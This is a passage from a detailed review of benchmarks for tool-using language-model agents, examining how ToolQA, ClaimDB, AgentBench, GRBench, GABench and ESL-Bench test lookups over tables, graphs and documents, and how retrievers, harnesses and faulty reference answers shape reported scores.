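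The pattern of errors fits this. When GPT-5-mini labelled a claim contradicted, it was right only 71.3% of the time, and wrongly labelling claims contradicted accounts for about three quarters of its errors. In the delayed-flights question, for example, an agent that counts every late departure would find that 30% of flights were delayed, and so could reject a true claim that 15% were. The published results don't show how often differences of definition cause these errors.

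### Do longer sessions make agents less accurate?

Theologitis and colleagues write that long interactions hurt performance. They plotted each model's accuracy against the average number of calls it made. The best models averaged about four to eight calls, and models that made more or fewer were less accurate. One careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens, and they argue that models lose focus as such results pile up.

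That explanation is plausible, but the plot compares different models with one another. A weak model's errors may be the cause of its many calls, not the result. Separating the two would require comparing short and long sessions of the same model on claims of equal difficulty. The plot also doesn't support a rule that fewer calls are better, since some of the weakest models often answered without looking at the database.

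### Claims that the data cannot settle

ToolQA's questions all have answers, so they don't test whether an agent notices that the data it needs is missing. ClaimDB tests this with claims labelled "not enough information". Theologitis and colleagues report that commercial models choose this label too rarely and open models choose it too often. GPT-5-mini missed 22% of the claims with that label, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 32%. Cogito 14B, an open model, recognised 97.3% of them, but only because it gave the label to most claims of every kind. The label was correct for 38.4% of the claims it was given to.

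Commercial models did not all use the label better than open ones. GPT-4.1-nano overused it as badly as Cogito did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well, recognising 86.9% of these claims and being right in 83.0% of the cases where it chose the label.

GPT-4o-mini's 10.7% needs a different explanation. Its published scores imply that it reached a verdict on only about 630 of the 1,000 claims. On the rest, it presumably hit the limit of 20 calls or failed in some other way. This would be especially likely on claims that the data can't settle, because an agent looking for a column that doesn't exist has no obvious point to stop.

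The label also covers some skills that are more interesting than others. Two thirds of the test claims with this label are opinions or "what if" claims, which an agent can often recognise from their wording without opening the database. The remaining third are about things the database does not record, so the agent has to read the schema and conclude that something is absent. Theologitis and colleagues made these claims harder by keeping only the ones closest in meaning to the original question and its answer. Their main results don't separate the three kinds, so a model that scores 78% on the label as a whole could be much worse at noticing missing data.

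## What do questions over graphs test?

Questions over graphs usually require an agent to move from node to node, because it has to read one node's links to find out which node to look at next. With a table, it can describe the rows it needs and let a program find them. ToolQA has 200 graph questions, all about DBLP, and the best agent in the 2023 tests answered 28% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones correctly.

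### The two networks and their tools

Zhuang and colleagues turned the DBLP records into two networks. AuthorNet links co-authors, and PaperNet links papers by citation. The prompt's worked examples use each of the agent's four tools.

| Tool | Call in the prompt | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| LoadGraph | `LoadGraph[dblp]` | A message that the graph is ready |
| NeighbourCheck | `NeighbourCheck[AuthorNet, Chao Zhang]` | Six names |
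| NodeCheck | `NodeCheck[PaperNet, Learning the Principle of Least Action with Reinforcement Learning.]` | The paper's title, year, venue, citation count, keywords, type and page numbers |
| EdgeCheck | `EdgeCheck[PaperNet, Chao Zhang, Weihong Lin]` | One joint paper, its title and its 95 citations |

After LoadGraph, each call covers only one node or one link. No graph tool can count, sort or average over many nodes the way SQL can over the rows of a table. The agent has to do that work itself or copy the data into the Python interpreter.

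The examples could also mislead an agent. The example EdgeCheck call uses PaperNet, although Chao Zhang and Weihong Lin are people and belong in AuthorNet. The record that NodeCheck returns has no list of authors, yet one of the easy question templates is about who wrote a given paper. Unless the working tool returns more than the example shows, the agent has no direct way to get from a title to its authors. One paper is listed in the data as "HRFormer: High-Resolution Vision Transformer for Dense Predict", so an agent that corrects "Predict" to "Prediction" will find nothing if the tool needs an exact match.

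### Lookups, rankings and ties

Most easy questions need one or two lookups, such as finding an author's organisation or the number of papers two people wrote together. Hard questions mostly require the agent to combine sets, rank things or find a path. Five of the ten hard templates require finding a maximum, for example "Who collaborated with {AUTHOR} most in the DBLP citation network?" The agent lists the author's collaborators and then checks the link to each one, which takes 21 calls for an author with 20 collaborators.

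Some hard questions take less work. One hard template asks for the total citations of all the papers two authors wrote together, and a single EdgeCheck call returns all the numbers the agent has to add up.

Rankings can also end in a tie. The six people whom NeighbourCheck returns for Chao Zhang are Zhang's six co-authors on HRFormer, a 2021 paper on image recognition. If that is the only paper behind those links, all six have collaborated with Zhang equally often, and "Who collaborated with Chao Zhang most?" has six right answers. An agent that picked one of them could be marked wrong because the reference answer names another.

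### Common collaborators: two calls and an intersection

Another hard template asks "How many common collaborators does {AUTHOR-1} have with {AUTHOR-2}?" If N(A) is the set of A's neighbours in the author network, the answer is the size of the intersection,

|N(A) ∩ N(B)|.

To count the collaborators that Chao Zhang and Weihong Lin share, the agent first calls NeighbourCheck on Zhang, which returns six collaborators, including Lin. Lin cannot be a shared collaborator, but the other five all wrote HRFormer with Lin, so the second call, on Lin, will return them too. The answer is 5, however many other collaborators Lin has.

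The planning is simple, but the model can make mistakes when it compares the lists. It can compare six names with ten by reading them. For two authors with 300 collaborators each, it would do better to compare the lists in Python, but then it has to copy all 600 names correctly.

### How many people connect two authors?

In one hard template, Zhuang and colleagues ask for the smallest number of people that one author would "need to know" to know another. The agent has to find the shortest path between the two authors. For example, the shortest chain of collaborators from A to B might be A, X, Y, B, which has three links.

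An agent that searches outward from A first lists A's 20 collaborators, which takes one call. It then lists the collaborators of each of those 20 people, which brings up to 400 new names. None of them is B, so it has to look up those 400 people as well, until B appears on someone's list. The search takes up to

1 + 20 + 400 = 421 calls.

An agent that searches from both ends lists A's collaborators and B's collaborators in two calls. It then looks up A's 20 collaborators and stops when one of their lists contains a collaborator of B. That takes up to

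1 + 1 + 20 = 22 calls.

For a chain of four links, the two limits are 8,421 and 42. Real searches are somewhat shorter because co-authors often share collaborators and the agent can skip anyone it has already looked up.

So the question tests whether the model thinks of a good search strategy. It also tests whether the harness allows enough calls, since an agent that understands the question can still run out of turns. Few harnesses would allow 421 calls, and even 22 is far more than the six in the longest worked example in ToolQA's prompt.

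The wording is also ambiguous. In the chain A, X, Y, B, two people are between A and B, so A "needs to know" two people, but the usual shortest-path program counts links and returns 3. A benchmark that accepts only one of these numbers will mark an agent wrong for giving the other, even if the agent found the right path.

### People who share a name

ToolQA's tools find people by name, and many computer scientists are named Chao Zhang. The Chao Zhang who helped create ToolQA is not the one who worked on HRFormer, and none of the ToolQA researcher's usual co-authors are among the six names in the example.

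Looking people up by name can go wrong in two ways. If the graph merges everyone with the same name into one node, it combines their collaborators and creates false shortcuts, because a path can enter the node through one Chao Zhang and leave through another. If the graph keeps them apart but the tool returns only one, the agent can't tell from the result that the others exist. The example looks like the second case.

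Neither problem lowers an agent's score as long as the program that computed the reference answers handled names the same way the tool does. But Zhuang and colleagues invite others to build better tools, and an agent whose tool could tell the namesakes apart might give a more accurate answer and be marked wrong.

*QuAD*, a newer set of questions about DBLP and the citation database OpenCitations, deals with this by attaching a unique identifier to a question when its wording, often an author's name, could refer to more than one thing (*Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, 2026). This makes the reference answer well defined, but an agent that receives the identifier no longer has to work out who the question is about.

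### Knowledge graphs: AgentBench and KBQA-Agent

The links in ToolQA's author network are all of one kind. A knowledge graph has thousands of kinds, called relations, and stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lima, capital of, Peru). An agent has to find out which relations a node has and choose one before it can follow a link.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight settings, one of which was Freebase, a general knowledge graph with more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. The 150 test questions on Freebase each took about 15 turns to solve. Answers were scored by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer is a set. For example, if the right answer has five names and the agent returns four of them and one wrong name, its F1 is 80%, because four fifths of its list is right and it has found four fifths of the answer.

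GPT-4 scored 58.8%, GPT-3.5 25.9% and Llama 2 70B, an open model, 8.0%. Across all the models, 67.9% of attempts ended because the agent ran out of turns or kept repeating itself. Only one of the other seven settings, a puzzle game, had a higher rate. Many of the models were weak even for 2023, but the rate is consistent with the arithmetic of the path question, where a poor choice of direction uses up the agent's turns.

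*Middleware for LLMs* (Gu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) introduces KBQA-Agent, which also uses Freebase. Each of its 500 questions involves at least three relations, or two relations plus a count or a maximum. Its seven tools include `get_relations`, `get_neighbors`, `intersection` and `count`.

Unlike ToolQA's tools, these store a large result and return only a label for it. One question asks for a website that is in the same category as Pixiv, a Japanese art site, and uses Facebook's web interface. When the agent asks for the websites in that category, it gets back only "variable #0". A second call stores the sites that use Facebook's interface as variable #1, and `intersection` can then find the sites in both sets. This is the same operation as in the question about common collaborators, but the model never has to read or copy the sites' names.

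Gu and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce faulty calls. In the first, the tool returns an error message explaining the problem, and the agent tries again. In the second, the model writes its thought and then chooses its next call from a short list of valid ones. With error messages alone, GPT-4's F1 was 55.1% and GPT-3.5's was 25.3%. With the list, they scored 59.3% and 34.3%, a larger gain for the weaker model. The best earlier method reached 27.1% with GPT-4.

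GPT-4 did best on questions that ask for a count, at 74.1%, and worst on those that ask for a maximum, at 42.6%. These scores don't measure whether a method can tell apart entities that share a name, because the researchers gave every method the correct Freebase entry for each name in the question.

They also tested whether a model could answer the questions without tools if it received part of the graph as text. With up to 200 relevant facts in the prompt, both GPT models had an F1 close to zero.

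### GRBench: ten graphs and four functions

*Graph Chain-of-Thought* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRBench, which was built much like ToolQA. Four doctoral students wrote 174 templates for ten graphs, which cover research papers, Amazon products, books, diseases and court cases. A program filled each template with ten sets of values to make 1,740 questions, and hand-written chains of functions computed the answers. GPT-4 rephrased each template in five ways, so the wording varies more than ToolQA's.

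The agent has four functions. One returns a node's neighbours and another returns its text. A third returns the number of neighbours of a given type, so the agent doesn't have to count a long list. The fourth, `RetrieveNode`, searches for a node by meaning, so it can find the right node even when the title is slightly wrong. The search also introduces errors, and Jin and colleagues found that agents sometimes relied on a word appearing in the text and missed its meaning.

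*Graph Counselor* (2025) counts 700 easy, 910 medium and 130 hard questions in GRBench. The answer to a hard GRBench question, such as which product would complement another, is not in the graph, so the agent has to infer it. ToolQA's hard questions mostly resemble GRBench's medium ones, which require several steps but have an answer in the data.

Jin and colleagues compared ways of giving GPT-3.5 access to the graphs, with GPT-4 as the judge of whether answers were right:

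| What GPT-3.5 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.5% |
| One retrieved node | 16.6% |
| The node and its neighbours | 23.1% |
| The node, its neighbours and their neighbours | 22.1% |
| The four functions, as an agent | 36.3% |

Giving the model more of the graph did not help much because the text grows quickly with each step outward. If every node has 20 neighbours, two steps reach 400 nodes. Models now accept far more text than GPT-3.5 did, which would allow perhaps one more step on such a graph. They still could not take in all of GRBench's legal graph, which has 84 million nodes.

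GPT-3.5 answered 19.5% of the questions correctly with no data (first row), while ChatGPT got 0% on the easy DBLP questions in ToolQA and 4% on the hard ones. Memory, guessing or a generous judge may therefore account for a good part of the agent's 36.3% (last row).

### GABench: 84 tools

*GABench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these tests. It has 10,400 tasks over 13 graphs, which range from 26 to more than 3.7 million nodes and cover social networks, citations, finance and molecules. The tasks fall into four equal groups: looking up facts, computing structural properties, making predictions with machine learning, and answering open-ended questions.

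The agent can use 84 tools, 54 of them for graph theory, such as finding cycles or measuring how central a node is. Since algorithms like shortest path are available as tools, the agent has to pick the right tool and give it the right input, instead of planning the search that takes 22 or 421 calls in ToolQA. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the other.

Tan and colleagues build a task in the opposite order from ToolQA. They choose a series of tools, run it to get an answer, and then write a question to match. This guarantees a solution, but the question may describe the steps less naturally than a person would. A language model writes the open-ended questions around realistic situations.

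Agents succeeded in fewer than 40% of attempts in most cases on the machine-learning and open-ended tasks, even with leading models of 2026. The tools for the machine-learning tasks check whether the agent's settings are valid and, if so, return a fixed accuracy without training a model. A failure on these tasks therefore means that the agent did not prepare the data or call the tools properly, and is not evidence of how well agents predict.

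Tan and colleagues also found that the choice of harness made a large difference, and that stronger models usually did better with fewer calls. As with ClaimDB, this comparison between models can't show that making fewer calls would improve any one model's results.

### How many reference answers are wrong?

These tests depend on correct reference answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 public datasets for question answering over knowledge graphs in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. Two annotators reviewed each question and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged 57% of the reference answers correct.

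Three of the 16 sets supplied the questions for both AgentBench's Freebase task and KBQA-Agent:

| Question set | Questions checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49% |
| GraphQuestions | 60 | 70% |

The samples are small, so the margin of error for GrailQA is about 12 percentage points either way. AgentBench and KBQA-Agent also use only selected questions from these sets, and the selected ones may be better or worse than the rest.

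What counts as an error matters even more. Some reference answers are wrong on any reading, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" in one set. Others were once true. The reference answer for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, the year in which maintenance of Freebase ended. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error, and it is one for a chatbot that answers from general knowledge. But an agent that looks up the president in Freebase should find Humala, so the question still tests the lookup correctly, and only an agent that ignored the graph would lose the point.

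An incomplete answer can also be correct for the graph. GrailQA gives only *Darwinius masillae* as the answer to a question about fossils from the Eocene period, although many other fossils are that old. If Freebase lists no others, the answer matches the graph. Zhang and colleagues report one rate per question set and don't separate these cases, so 57% probably underestimates how often the answers agree with the graph. GPT-4's F1 of about 59% on both Freebase benchmarks also suggests this, since an agent would seldom reproduce an arbitrary mistake.

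*CBench* (2021) had already reported faulty entries in automatically generated question sets, and answers that became outdated as the graphs changed. It also pointed out that maintainers can rerun the query behind each answer if the set includes it, but must otherwise redo the work by hand.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, on that principle. A language model explores part of Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers still update, and writes a question, an answer and a query. A program runs the query, allowing up to three attempts to repair it, and keeps the question only if the result matches the answer. This check reduced 15,451 candidates to 10,787. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found 289 correct.

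Cleaner answers did not make the benchmark a better test of tool use. GPT-4o answered 54% of the questions correctly without access to Wikidata, and the best system that could search the graph reached 60% with the same model. GPT-4o reached 85% when given exactly the facts it needed. The gap between 60% and 85% suggests that finding the right part of the graph was the main difficulty, but the benchmark is a weak measure of this because the model can answer more than half of the questions from memory.

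Repairs can also change a score without any change in the system. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, from the QuAD team, reports that some reference queries used the wrong relation or computed totals incorrectly. Others returned an arbitrary part of a longer list, so a correct answer could contain different rows from the reference. The team's own system recovered to an F1 of 79.0% only after the team rewrote the queries to give the same result every time. Using the same test to score their system could have biased the repairs, though the team says it followed what each query was meant to do and not what the system returned.

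*WorkSurface-Bench* (2026) tests office agents that search graphs, tables and documents, and uses both a program and human reviewers to check its questions. The program confirmed that all 600 questions involving a graph have valid nodes, paths or complete sets of neighbours. It can't detect a question whose wording doesn't match its path, so three people also reviewed 200 of the benchmark's questions, 105 of which involve a graph. By majority vote, they found every answer correct and every question unambiguous. Since they found no errors in the 105 graph questions, the true error rate for such questions is probably below about 3%.

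## What do questions over documents test?

ToolQA has 400 questions over documents, half about the personal agenda and half about the machine learning papers in SciREX. The agent can read this text only through a retriever, so its score depends partly on the retriever, which it does not control.

### How a retriever finds passages

Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model. This model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Chroma, the database that ToolQA's retriever uses, stores the vectors. When the agent sends a query, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the retriever returns the k passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a query vector q and a passage vector p is

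cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A retriever of this kind returns k passages no matter how many in the collection are relevant. Neither the ToolQA paper nor the instructions in its repository give the value of k. In both of the prompt's worked examples that use a retriever, it returns a single passage.

The passage closest to the question may also be the wrong one. Shen and colleagues saw this when they used retrieval to choose a written guide for their ToolQA agent. On 180 questions, plain vector search picked a guide for the right database but the wrong procedure 37 times. A retriever that also learned from earlier attempts which guides had helped made that mistake 16 times.

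### Finding one event

The agenda entry about Stephen's opera performance has two sentences giving the date, place, name and times, followed by two praising the music and the venue. The praise doesn't make the entry harder to find for the question "Where did Stephen's Opera performance take place?", because the question is also about opera. The agenda has about 95 entries for each of its 100 names, and few of Stephen's are likely to be operas.

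Another easy template, "What did {NAME} do from {START-TIME} to {END-TIME} on {DATE}?", is harder to search for. The agent has to find the event, so its query can include only the name, date and times. Embedding models tend to give "January 28" and "January 29" similar vectors, so the retriever may return the person's events from other days. A search for exact words should do better if the passage writes the date the same way as the query.

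Once the agent has retrieved the right passage, it has little left to do. It checks the name and date and copies the place, or subtracts 7:00 PM from 9:00 PM to find how long Stephen was there.

### How many events happen on 29 January?

One of the hard templates is "How many events happen on {DATE} in the agenda table?" The average day has 26 events. If the retriever returns five passages, all for the right day, the agent has seen about a fifth of the events and can't tell from the observation how many more there are.

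The agent could search again for morning events, then for medical appointments, then for concerts, and merge the results. The count would rise with each search, but the agent would have no way to know when it was complete, and exact match gives no credit for an incomplete count, whether it is 5 or 25. The agent could also search for each person on that date, but that would take 100 calls, and no tool lists the names.

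If the agenda were a table, one query would be enough:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM agenda WHERE Date = '2022-01-29';
```

The program that computed the reference answers presumably counted the original records in this way. The agent has only the prose that ChatGPT wrote from those records, because Zhuang and colleagues don't let agents use the raw data. An agent that always answered 26 would be right about 8% of the time if the events fall on random days.

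Three of the other hard agenda templates need complete lists too:

- To find who is unavailable at a certain time, the agent has to check every event that day.
- To find a free slot for a meeting with someone, it has to know all of that person's events that day.
- To find on how many dates a person has something scheduled, it has to collect about 95 entries and count repeated dates once. With random dates, the expected answer is 365 × (1 − (364/365)⁹⁵), or about 84.

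The fifth template asks what events a person has on a given date. A retriever is often enough for this, because in about three quarters of cases the person has only one event that day.

So most of the hard agenda questions are close to unanswerable with a retriever that returns a few passages, however good the model is. A different search tool would change that. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes a tool that ranks up to 1,000 results by the words they share with the query, shows the first five, and lets the agent page through the rest, ten at a time by default. Five calls would show 45 entries, which could cover a whole day if the ranking put that day's events first. Some models could now also read the whole agenda at once, which is about 700,000 tokens at roughly 75 tokens an entry.

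### Finding a score in 438 papers

In the prompt's worked example for SciREX, the question is how well a method called FRRN scores at labeling every pixel of the images in Cityscapes, a dataset of city street photographs. The agent searches with nearly the whole question, retrieves a passage in which "our approach" achieves an intersection-over-union score of 71.8% on Cityscapes, and answers 71.8%.

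The passage never mentions FRRN, so the agent has to assume, correctly in this case, that "our approach" means FRRN. But any paper about Cityscapes may contain a similar sentence with a different number, and a retriever could easily rank that sentence higher. The agent could not detect the error unless it searched again for the method's name. Splitting papers into passages causes this problem because it can separate a method's name from its score.

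The hard SciREX templates have the same defect as the agenda count. Answering "Which method achieves the highest {METRIC} score on {DATASET} dataset for {TASK} task?" requires every score on that dataset in the collection. A passage in which one paper reports the best result so far isn't enough, since a later paper may have beaten it. Reading everything is also less practical than with the agenda. If a paper averages 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, the 438 papers come to about 3.5 million tokens.

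### Is the agent or the retriever at fault?

Let r be the chance that the retriever returns what the agent needs, a the chance that the agent then answers correctly, and g the chance that it answers correctly without the right passage. The expected score is

r·a + (1 − r)·g.

If r is 20%, a is 90% and g is 2%, the score is about 20%. A perfect reader (a = 100%) would raise it to about 22%, while a retriever that succeeded 60% of the time would raise it to about 55%. The published scores don't separate r from a. Zhuang and colleagues list "low-quality retrieval" among the causes of failure, but the number of failures with that label doesn't give r either.

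There is indirect evidence that the retriever matters a lot on SciREX. In *Reason-Plan-ReAct*, Molinari and Ciravegna (2025) ran four open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters as ReAct agents. The models averaged 13% on the hard SciREX questions, with a standard deviation between them that rounded to zero. On the hard Yelp questions, they averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 26 points. Low scores leave less room for differences, but the hard flight questions also averaged 13% and had a standard deviation of 7 points. Since model size made almost no difference on the hard SciREX questions, the limit there probably lies outside the model.

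However, one of the four models, Qwen3-32B, reached 33% on the same questions with Reflexion, a harness that has the agent review a failed attempt and try again. Scores were also lower on the easy SciREX questions, which averaged 9%, than on the hard ones. This is probably because easy questions need an exact number, while many hard ones ask for a dataset or a metric, which a model can sometimes guess.

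A direct test would keep the same model and change only the retriever. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) does this for a related task, finding the hypothesis that an article tests. The models always received five passages. Their average F1 was 0.43 with a standard retriever, 0.47 when a language model picked the five best of 30 candidates, and 0.50 when the researchers also trained the retriever for the task.

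ToolQA's document scores are hard to compare because teams can use their own retrievers. If one team reports 30% on the agenda questions and another reports 60%, the second may have a better model, a better search tool or a larger k. To tell these apart, the second team would have to run the first team's model with the second team's retriever.

Whatever the retriever, the agent still has to pick the right source, word the query, and recognise when a passage is about the wrong person or paper. When picking a source, the models of 2023 often confused SciREX with the DBLP graph, since both are about research papers.

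### ESL-Bench: the same records with and without a database

The agenda raises the question of how much better an agent would do if it could query the records as a database. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on invented health records for 100 people. Each person's records cover one to five years and include a profile, daily readings from devices such as a fitness watch, about seven medical examinations and a log of about 188 events, such as a cold or a new jogging routine.

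A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote the profiles, events and examination texts, and estimated how strongly each event affects each measurement. A program then computed each daily reading as the sum of the person's normal level, a weekday effect, a carry-over from the day before, the effects of ongoing events and random noise. An event's effect builds up along an S-shaped curve and fades after the event ends.

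Suppose that jogging lowers a person's resting heart rate by 6 beats a minute, and that the effect takes 10 days to build up and 15 days to fade (these numbers are invented). Under Li and colleagues' formula, the heart rate is 3 beats lower on day 5 and 5.7 beats lower on day 10. Five days after the person stops, it is still 2.2 beats lower. About nine events are active on a typical day, so several such effects overlap.

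Because a program applied these effects, it can also compute the answer to a question like "which events contributed most to this drop?", which real medical records seldom settle. Each person comes with 100 questions, 20 of each of five kinds:

- Lookup questions ask for a value, such as the resting heart rate on a date.
- Trend questions ask how a measurement changed, for example in which month the step count was highest.
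- Comparison questions set events or periods side by side. One asks which events affect at least one of the same measurements as a high-sodium diet.
- Anomaly questions ask about abnormal results.
- Explanation questions ask which events caused a change.

A program first checks the answer, allowing a 1% error in numbers. If the answer passes, GPT-4.1 grades its quality, so the scores below are average grades.

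Li and colleagues tested three approaches. Six models worked as agents with tools for looking up, querying, reading and searching the records. Three versions of a database agent called Theta sent structured requests to filter, total and join the records. The third approach, HippoRAG, stores the records as linked pieces of text and retrieves k of them for each question. Theta and HippoRAG ran on GPT-5.4.

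| Method | All | Comparison | Lookup | Trend | Explanation | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents with tools* | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 62.9% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 94.8% | 25.3% | 64.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 42.7% | 50.8% | 87.0% | 25.6% | 72.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 49.6% | 43.7% | 43.1% | 87.0% | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 32.0% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 17.9% | 75.7% |
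| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 45.2% | 43.1% | 76.5% | 20.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4% | 41.0% | 52.7% | 71.0% | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| *Database agents* | | | | | | |
| Theta General | 57.9% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 26.4% | 66.1% |
| Theta Expert | 56.4% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 49.5% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Theta Smart Expert | 47.6% | 67.7% | 81.8% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 43.8% |
| *Retrieval* | | | | | | |
| HippoRAG, k = 10 | 37.5% | 7.7% | 62.4% | 32.5% | 14.6% | 61.6% |
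| HippoRAG, k = 20 | 36.2% | 5.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 23.3% | 42.9% |
| HippoRAG, k = 50 | 37.7% | 18.1% | 67.7% | 38.0% | 17.9% | 35.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the methods that ran on GPT-5.4. Comparison questions need facts from many parts of the record, as the agenda count does. On these, retrieval scored 5% to 18%, the agent with tools 32% and the database agents 67% to 68%. (In their text, Li and colleagues give 2% as the lowest retrieval score and count 13 methods, so their table may leave one out.) On lookup questions, which one passage can often answer, retrieval scored 61% to 68% and beat GPT-5.4 with tools.

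Returning 50 passages instead of 10 raised the comparison score from 7.7% to 18.1%, but the anomaly score fell from 61.6% to 35.7% and the overall score barely changed.

Two of the errors that Li and colleagues examined show the difference between a retriever's mistake and an agent's. In one, HippoRAG had to find events that affect systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading. It also retrieved a passage about diastolic pressure, the lower number, and the model added an event that didn't belong. In the other, GPT-5.2 had to compare a person's heart rate during an event with the 14 days before it. It found the right event but counted back from the event's end date instead of its start, so the 14 days overlapped with the event.

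The results have some limits. The database agents seem to be the researchers' own product, since the researchers use thetahealth.ai addresses. Li and colleagues sorted questions into easy, medium and hard by how well a strong agent answered them, so the fall in scores from easy to hard partly results from the sorting. Most of the data is daily numbers, which suit a database far better than a text search. ESL-Bench therefore gives strong evidence against using retrieval for records like these, but much weaker evidence about prose such as a doctor's letters.

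### Finding every relevant paper

Real document collections often have no database behind them, so an agent that needs a complete list has to keep searching. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes PaperQA2, an agent for scientific questions. It is prompted to look for more papers, follow the citations in those it has found and search again with a different phrase. It may answer once it has five or more pieces of evidence from several sources. This rule suits questions that a few good passages can settle, but not those that need a complete list.

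*TaxoBench* (2026) tests the second kind of task. It gives the topics of expert surveys to deep research agents, which run long series of searches and write up the results, and measures what share of the papers cited in the surveys they find. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9%. The best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25.1%, but the newer agents found more mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise. Some of the misses may be a matter of judgement, because a second expert writing on the same topic would not cite exactly the same papers.

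## How have agents scored on ToolQA since 2023?

In 2023, the best agents answered 43.1% of ToolQA's easy questions and 8.2% of the hard ones. Average scores in later studies range from below 20% to 98%. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but scores also vary because each study chose its own questions, version of the tools and amount of advice for the agent.

### The first scores

Zhuang and colleagues compared ChatGPT without tools, Chameleon (which plans all its tool calls in advance) and ReAct agents. The ReAct agents ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (GPT-3 in the table below) and gpt-3.5-turbo (GPT-3.5). They had no access to GPT-4.

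Chameleon averaged 10.6% on the easy questions and 1.9% on the hard ones, so on hard questions it did no better than ChatGPT without tools. The ReAct agents scored as follows:

| Domain | Easy, GPT-3 | Easy, GPT-3.5 | Hard, GPT-3 | Hard, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 90% | 81% | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| Yelp | 77% | 64% | 3% | 8% |
| Flights | 61% | 48% | 3% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 32% | 23% | none | none |
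| Agenda | 29% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| DBLP | 28% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| Airbnb | 25% | 29% | 0% | 7% |
| SciREX | 3% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| Average | 43.1% | 36.8% | 5.1% | 8.2% |

The low Airbnb scores are surprising, because most of the easy Airbnb questions are plain lookups. The table's column names may be part of the reason. One is `NAME`, in capitals, and another is `room type`, with a space where a programmer would expect an underscore.

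On average, GPT-3 did better on the easy questions and GPT-3.5 on the hard ones. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that easy questions mostly depend on copying the format of the example calls, which GPT-3 did better, while hard questions depend on reasoning and coding, where GPT-3.5 was stronger. The scores on the DBLP graph don't fit this explanation, since GPT-3 answered 19% of the hard questions correctly and GPT-3.5 only 5%.

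### What went wrong in 2023

Zhuang and colleagues reviewed the GPT-3.5 agent's errors by hand. The most common error was a tool call with wrong arguments, accounting for 44.56% of 377 error cases on easy questions and 48.23% of 436 on hard ones. The agent also searched the wrong source and invented observations. Less often, it called tools that did not exist, exceeded the model's input limit, or misread an observation. Invented observations and input that was too long were slightly more common on hard questions.

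The totals of 377 failures on easy questions and 436 on hard ones are lower than the success rates imply. The agent answered 294 of the 800 easy questions correctly, so it failed 506. It failed about 667 of the hard questions. The researchers do not explain the gap in their discussion of the errors. They may have counted only the failures whose cause they could identify, or only a sample.

The uncounted failures make the share due to wrong arguments uncertain. Wrong arguments account for 168 of the 377 counted failures on easy questions and about 210 of the 436 on hard ones. Their share of all failures would be about a third on both sets if none of the uncounted failures involved wrong arguments, and 59% on easy questions and 66% on hard ones if all of them did.

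Agents that pass a wrong argument have often chosen a sensible tool without knowing what input it required, such as the exact column name or date format. Zhuang and colleagues suggested training models on examples of tool use to reduce such errors.

### Written advice and training

*Memento No More* tried this in 2025 with Llama-3.1-70B, and also measured how well the agent did with written advice and no training. The researchers used 1,076 questions from six domains. They left out GSM8K because their agent writes Python code and needs no calculator, and SciREX because its retriever was unreliable. For most SciREX questions, even several queries written by people did not consistently retrieve the relevant passages. This is more direct evidence than the earlier scores that the retriever, not the model, limits results on SciREX.

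The researchers also reviewed the remaining questions, correcting some reference answers and removing questions that were ambiguous or that no agent could reliably answer. For example, they kept 140 of the 200 agenda questions. The resulting set is fairer than the original but also easier.

The researchers also changed the tools. The agent calls them as Python functions, so it can store a result and process it in code. The agenda retriever lets the agent choose how many passages to fetch. One of the researchers' hints recommends fetching 1,000 passages about a person and keeping only those that mention the right date, which makes complete lists possible. The graph tool's record of a paper now includes the authors.

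With only descriptions of these tools, Llama answered 61.0% of the test questions correctly. The researchers then studied its failures on separate training questions and wrote advice to prevent each error, such as telling the agent to convert a departure time stored as 1842.0 to 18:42. With the advice for all six domains in its prompt, Llama scored 88.4%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with advice tuned to its own mistakes.

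Llama reached 96.9% when its prompt contained only the advice for the question's own domain, 8.5 points more than when it contained the advice for every domain. The researchers attribute the lower score to the long, complicated prompt.

They then trained Llama to behave as if it had read the advice. Let s be everything in the trajectory so far, a the agent's next action, h(s) the advice, θ₁ the model's original weights and θ₂ the weights after training. The aim was

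π_θ₂(a | s) ≈ π_θ₁(a | s, h(s)),

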